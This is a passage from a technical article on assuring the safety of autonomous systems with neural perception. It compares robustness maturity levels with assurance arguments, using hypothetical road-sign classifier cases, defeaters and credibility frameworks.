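A controller can also use certificates to determine when to be careful. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present DeepDECS, a method that runs one or more checks on every prediction. One check is whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and another is whether the prediction is locally robust. Two checks sort the predictions into four groups, and the developer measures the network's accuracy in each group on representative test data. Calinescu and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for predictions that passed more checks.

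These accuracies go into a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state of the system to the next. A program then searches for controllers that meet the system's requirements. In one example, a robot travels between waypoints, and at each one a network predicts whether the robot is about to collide with another moving machine. The robot can continue or wait. Its controller must give it at least a 0.9 probability of completing the journey without a collision and, within that limit, balance safety against time.

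A hypothetical example shows how the sorting can help. Suppose the robot makes ten moves, each after the network has predicted a clear path, and every wrong prediction leads to a collision. 80 percent of these predictions pass the checks, and they are wrong 0.5 percent of the time. The other 20 percent fail, and they are wrong 10 percent of the time.

| What the robot does after a failed check | Chance of no collision | Average number of waits |
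|---|---|---|
| Always continues | 78% | 0 |
| Continues 24 percent of the time, otherwise waits | 90% | 1.8 |
| Always waits for a new prediction | 95% | 2.5 |

The network is the same in all three rows. The middle row just meets the requirement and takes less time than the last one. Here the certificate only has to be a useful sign that an answer is right, not proof of it, and the developer measures how useful it is.

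That measurement adds the assumption that the test data represent actual use. This assumption would fail if an attacker could produce wrong answers with large certified radii. The verifier must also be fast enough to run during operation. Grese and Pasareanu suggest verifying larger regions in advance and giving the controller a searchable list of them, so that it only has to check whether an input falls inside one.

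The calculation in the table also assumes that waiting produces a new, independent prediction. If the other machine is in poor light, the second prediction may repeat the first error. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by estimating separate error probabilities for each environment, so its Markov chain can account for a shared cause such as poor light. The model still treats errors as independent if it leaves out their shared cause.

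Retraining the network changes the accuracies, so a controller designed for the old ones may no longer meet its requirements. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to calculate a new controller whenever the network changes.

### Safe systems with fragile components

A component can be fragile and still be part of a safe system if its errors are harmless or something else catches them. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, the component violates safety only if it misses a stop sign and fails to warn that it might be wrong. Even then, the car may have another source of information, such as a map, so the violation does not necessarily lead to a hazard.

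Engineers can also design the controller to tolerate fragile perception. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, use a statistical model to calculate a set of states that contains the vehicle's true state with high confidence. They then train a controller that is provably robust to this uncertainty, and test the method on tasks that include simulated lane keeping. The perception system is still as fragile, but the safety claim now depends on how often the true state lies outside the set.

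*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a simpler remedy for collision-avoidance networks that compress a table. Developers compare the network with the table at every grid point and store the table's advice wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks the stored entries first and runs the network only if it finds no match. In the best designs, the networks matched the table at 97 percent or more of the points, and the combined system matched it at all of them. For horizontal advice, the combined system was also almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

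This guarantee does not need local robustness certificates, because the developers checked every grid point directly. It does not cover situations between the points, although an earlier version of the method verified whole boxes. It also requires a known right answer for every input, which exists for a table but not for photographs of road signs.

"Right" here means only that the system agrees with the table. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that researchers had found the original ACAS X proposal, from which these systems descend, to be unsafe. If following the table leads to a collision, a network that reproduces the table perfectly will lead to the same collision, so even a component without errors needs a closed-loop analysis.

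## How a score and an argument treat the same certificate in six cases

If one of the five premises fails, an assurance argument no longer supports its conclusion, but a maturity level may stay the same. The following hypothetical robustness scale illustrates the difference.

| Level | What the team has done |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the following |
| 1 | Tested the network on pictures with random noise |
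| 2 | Searched for adversarial examples with an attack program |
| 3 | Run a sound verifier |

A network gets the highest level whose criterion its team has met. The order of the levels makes sense when the network, images and perturbation set are the same, but they seldom are.

### The six cases

Five of the six cases concern a car's road-sign classifier, which is allowed at most one dangerous misreading per 100,000 signs. All the figures are invented.

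A team certifies 10,000 pictures at a radius of 0.0001 of the brightness range, which is about a fortieth of one grey level. The original is therefore the only picture in each perturbation set that an ordinary image file can store. If the classifier reads its pictures directly from such files, the certificates add nothing to 10,000 ordinary test runs, but the team still gets level 3.

Another team's warehouse vehicle uses a small network to decide whether to brake, based on the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed. In 3,000 independent measurements, the sensors were never wrong by more than 5 centimetres or 0.1 metres per second. A verifier proves that the network makes the right decision, calculated from the stopping distance, for all errors up to this size around each test situation. This is also level 3, but here the measurements support the relevant perturbations premise. However,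 they show with 95 percent confidence only that larger errors affect at most 0.1 percent of readings. If at most 1 reading in 10,000 may lead to a wrong decision, the team needs about 30,000 measurements with no larger errors, or evidence that larger errors are harmless.

A classifier that labels every picture "80" is perfectly robust, so it also gets level 3, even though it misclassifies nine signs in ten if only one in ten is an 80 sign.

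For a fourth network, the verifier proves that the classifier is right throughout the perturbation set for 6,000 of 10,000 pictures, and runs out of time on the other 4,000. The team gets level 3. Allowing for sampling error, the proofs support only an upper bound of about 41 percent on the failure rate. The actual rate may be far lower, but the team needs other evidence to show that.

A fifth team certifies its classifier against uniform brightness shifts of up to 50 levels, the largest shift it measured in low sun. The verifier proves robustness for 9,999 of 10,000 pictures. For the remaining picture, it finds that a shift of 48 levels makes the classifier read a 30 sign as an 80 sign. The team's maturity level is 3.

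The last classifier has no certificates because no verifier can handle it. Its team has driven past 300,000 signs that represent the operational profile, labelled them independently and found no dangerous misreading. This supports the limit of 1 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence. The level is still 0, because ordinary driving involves neither artificial noise nor an attack program.

| Case | Level | What the argument can conclude | Premise that matters most |
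|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible radius | 3 | No more than from ordinary tests | Relevant perturbations, unsupported |
| Measured sensor error | 3 | The network tolerates nearly all real sensor errors in the tested situations | Operational coverage, still open |
| Constant classifier | 3 | The classifier is unusable | Correct label, false |
| Unknown on 40 percent | 3 | The failure rate is at most about 41 percent | Operational coverage, far too weak |
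| Counterexample in low sun | 3 | Low sun can cause a dangerous misreading | System effect, which now needs a new look |
| Long test record, no certificate | 0 | The failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | System effect, still open |

### Where the two assessments agree and diverge

The level and the argument agree best on the warehouse vehicle, where a proof covers a perturbation set that somebody measured. They partly agree on the classifier with 4,000 unknowns, since the 6,000 proofs are evidence. They differ most on the constant classifier and the classifier with the long test record. A manager who chose a road-sign classifier by its level would reject the only one with evidence that it meets the car's limit.

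Level 3 depends only on whether a sound verifier ran. The argument also uses the contents of the perturbation set, the labels, the verdicts and the origin of the pictures. It can use any kind of evidence, so a team without certificates can still support its claim.

An assessor who used every row of PCMM, not just one, would also look for a comparison with real-world measurements. Any such comparison would show that the constant classifier is useless, but the team could still score well by documenting the result carefully, because PCMM scores depend mostly on the work done rather than on how good the results are.

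The test record also has weaknesses that the table leaves out. It is no evidence that the system can withstand an attacker, who may design a sticker that no car has driven past. It also counts as evidence only if the team checked the readings, and not just whether accidents happened. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

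### Why a counterexample and a proof count differently

One counterexample refutes local robustness at an input, and a proof establishes it. The proof supports a safety claim only when combined with the five premises, which are general statements about the fleet's computers, the roads and the weather.

A counterexample doesn't automatically refute a safety claim either. The team has to confirm that the car's own computer gives the wrong answer, that people agree on the label, that such a disturbance occurs on real roads, and that the misreading could cause harm. These checks correspond to four of the premises, but each is much easier than supporting the premise in general because it concerns a single picture.

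With one failure in 10,000 pictures, the claim that low sun never turns a 30 into an 80 is false, but a claim about how often it does may still hold. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of vulnerable signs is about 0.047 percent. If brightness shifts strong enough to cause the error affect 1 percent of signs at random, the error occurs at most about once in 210,000 signs, which is within the car's limit. However, low sun does not affect signs at random. A vulnerable sign on a westbound road could face the same glare every clear evening, and every car that passed would misread it.

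A maturity level awarded for running a verifier rises whatever the verdict, so it is less informative about robustness than a single verdict. Suppose a manager considers it equally likely that a classifier is robust at 90 percent of signs or at only 10 percent. The team runs a complete verifier and moves from level 2 to level 3. If the manager learns only the new level, the odds stay even, because the team would have reached level 3 with either verdict. If the manager learns that the verifier found a proof for one randomly chosen sign, the probability that the classifier is robust at 90 percent of signs rises from 50 to 90 percent. After a counterexample, it would fall to 10 percent.

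Teams that run verifiers may also be more careful in other ways, so higher levels could still correlate with better networks. Safety standards make a similar assumption when they prescribe stricter development processes for components at higher integrity levels. Weaver, Fenn and Kelly, in *A Pragmatic Approach to Reasoning about the Assurance of Safety Arguments*, question whether such components are less prone to critical failures. Somebody would likewise have to measure whether networks at higher robustness levels are better.

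Assurance arguments have a standard way to deal with bad news. Engineers call any reason to doubt an argument a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false, such as the misread 30 sign.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason why evidence may be unreliable, such as a bug in the verifier.
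- An undercutting defeater identifies a gap between the evidence and the claim, such as rain that lies outside the perturbation set.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, a team must defeat or mitigate each defeater, or present it as a residual risk that somebody must accept before the system is used. The made-up scale has no place to record any of these three outcomes.

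### Rewarding the result

The most direct repair is to make level 3 depend on the outcome. The criterion could require correct, certified answers on 99.9 percent of representative pictures, for a perturbation set derived from the safety requirements. The classifiers with the negligible radius, the constant answer and the 4,000 unknowns would then fail. The one with the counterexample would pass, at 99.99 percent, so the criterion also needs to exclude classifiers with known counterexamples that involve dangerous confusions. The classifier with the long test record would stay at level 0 unless the scale accepted any sound evidence of a low failure rate.

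The drawback is that the derivation requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the system with an existing one, consulting standards or asking people who know the setting well. The grade would also depend on the rest of the car, so a less accurate map could lower the grade without any change to the classifier.

This repair also merges maturity with adequacy. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (Lin and Dinh, 2020) recommends assessing the two as independently as possible, to reduce the risk that people misunderstand or misuse maturity levels. The repair also gives a team less reason to look for counterexamples, because finding one would lower its maturity level.

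### Attaching a record to the level

A scale could instead keep its criterion and require a record of what the verifier did. For the classifier with the unknowns, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The answer equals the label throughout the perturbation set |
| Perturbation set | The same number, up to 50 levels, added to or subtracted from every pixel value |
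| Inputs | 10,000 pictures from test drives, 2,000 of them at night |
| Network version | The 8-bit version installed in the car, with its checksum |
| Tool | Name and version of the verifier, its arithmetic and the time limit per picture |
| Results | 6,000 proved, 0 refuted, 4,000 unknown |

Such a record would reveal the problem in each of the four weak cases with certificates. Unknown results need their own entry because merging them with other results is misleading. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes four ratings and gives the lowest to systems that assessors don't have enough access to evaluate, one step below systems that fail to meet basic industry expectations. The worst-rated stage of development determines the overall rating. These rules give suppliers a good reason to grant access, but they would be too harsh for verifier results, because a network with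 one undecided image would rank below a network with a thousand counterexamples.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for recording doubts. It draws on 46 publications to list 16 things to document about a defeater, including how it was found, which version of the system it affects, the conditions in which it applies, and the risk that remains after mitigation. A card for the misread 30 sign would record that the verifier found the misreading, that it requires a shift of 48 levels, and whether the map check would catch it. The cards also keep objections the team rejected, so a later reviewer can reopen one if conditions change.

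Records take work to maintain because every retraining makes the old entries obsolete. Readers also have to know what a perturbation set is to understand them, and a busy manager may look only at the level. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards in two case studies and left user studies to future work, so it is unclear how much the cards help reviewers.

### Using the level only for planning

The third repair leaves the scale unchanged and restricts its use. A project manager uses the level to see what work the team still has to do, and the decision to put the car on the road rests on the assurance argument alone. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, a NASA proposal by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, distinguishes the rigour a project requires from the rigour it has achieved. The team with the long test record would learn from the made-up scale that it has never run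 an attack program, which is useful to know if somebody might tamper with signs.

Oberkampf and colleagues intended this division of labour for PCMM, and it seems the most sensible option for a safety-critical component, preferably with a record attached. It takes the most work, because the team has to maintain both a scale and an argument. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, note that the extra effort already discourages practitioners from calculating confidence in an argument. The restriction is also hard to enforce, because once a level exists, a customer can make it a condition of purchase in a contract.

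### Published proposals that combine levels with arguments

Nuclear engineers have already put graded levels inside assurance arguments. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019), a draft report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, assesses models that predict when boiling water will suddenly carry much less heat away from reactor fuel. It divides the main goal, that a model can be trusted for its purpose, into subgoals in the style of GSN. Each lowest-level subgoal has a table ranking possible evidence from least to most convincing.

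The example used to explain the method is a driver crossing a bridge. The claim "It is safe to drive over the bridge" becomes two subgoals, that the bridge can bear the car's weight and that no natural disaster will happen during the crossing. A commuter would accept weak evidence for both, but a haulier with an oversized load would want much more. The final decision is always a yes or no on whether to cross.

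The same method would suit the five premises. For the premise that the perturbations are relevant, the weakest evidence might be that other researchers use the same radius. Stronger evidence might be an engineer's estimate, then test drives with a similar camera, then a year of test drives with the car's own camera. The negligible radius would be at the bottom of this ranking. Kaizer and colleagues require each subgoal to be necessary, so a counterexample to any subgoal would make the main goal fail rather than just get a low rank. The five premises are not necessary in this strict sense, because a car can be safe for reasons the argument does not mention.

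Two proposals go further and calculate a number. *A framework for assessment of predictive capability maturity* turns each PCMM attribute into a claim and uses a maturity level to express how well the evidence supports that claim. It then calculates the distance between the achieved and target levels, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities).

Lin and Dinh also use a Bayesian network, and they grade a simulation's accuracy in experiments separately from whether those experiments apply to the intended use. In one example, engineers want to predict the flow in a straight channel and have data from four experiments. One used a curved pipe, one covered only much slower flow, and one had measurement errors twice as large as the speed being measured. Only the fourth applies, however well the simulation matched the others. A certificate at a negligible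 radius would fail this kind of test regardless of the number of proofs. Lin and Dinh acknowledge that the probabilities they assign to beliefs are arbitrary, so the final figure is less objective than it looks.

The levels in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, from T0 to T5, grade the claim itself. Each level applies to one robot with a specified task, environment and body of evidence, and cannot exceed the level of the least well supported safety-critical aspect. An assessor can lower it when evidence expires, the configuration changes or an incident remains unresolved. Under a rule like this, a confirmed misreading could lower a classifier's level, which can't happen on the made-up scale. The survey leaves all numerical thresholds to later standards for each field. Its rule about the weakest aspect may be too lenient, because tolerable errors in separate models can add up to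 an intolerable one when engineers connect the models, as Barbedienne and colleagues point out.

### Whether arguments deserve more trust

Arguments depend on judgment too. Lin and Dinh object that arguments rely heavily on expert opinion at every step, and that reaching agreement can take a lot of resources when the experts have different backgrounds. Lane, Gorman and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method*, accept that expert judgment may be enough for well-established uses of simulation software, but not for the first use of its kind. Most learned components in cars and aircraft are closer to a first use.

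An argument can also be persuasive but wrong. The people who write it usually want the system approved, and *CoDefeater* (2024) warns that trying only to prove a claim may lead to confirmation bias, citing the crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example. Gohar and colleagues add that teams that document defeaters poorly can game an audit and create false confidence.

Counting defeaters doesn't solve this problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of how many of the known defeaters a team has resolved, for example four out of five. The count is the same whether the fifth is a minor doubt about lens distortion or the discovery that the radius is negligible. A team can also improve its ratio by adding and resolving trivial defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites Bloomfield and Rushby's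 view that no single measurement can express confidence in an argument.

The best reply to these objections is that a critic can challenge a stated premise. If an argument includes the premise that disturbances on the road stay within 0.0001 of the brightness range, anyone with a camera can refute it. The statement that the classifier has reached level 3 is true, so a critic who is given only that statement has nothing to refute. Kaizer and colleagues make the same point about their bridge, where a reader can see at once that neither subgoal covers the other drivers or the weight of their vehicles.

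This advantage depends on somebody competent looking for faults. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore calls for a systematic search for defeaters and a record of the ones the team has answered. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. For the road-sign classifier, someone writing the counter-case might collect the worst pictures from the test drives and try to show that the car would speed.

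Unwritten premises are harder to challenge. A constant classifier could pass review if the argument never mentioned labels and the reviewer did not notice the omission. Templates and fixed lists of premises reduce this risk, but they mostly reflect errors engineers have already seen. To avoid this limitation, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, a conference presentation by Kaizer, starts from axioms that must be true of any credible model and checks each one. It covers models that predict physical values, such as an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway, but not classifiers of road signs.
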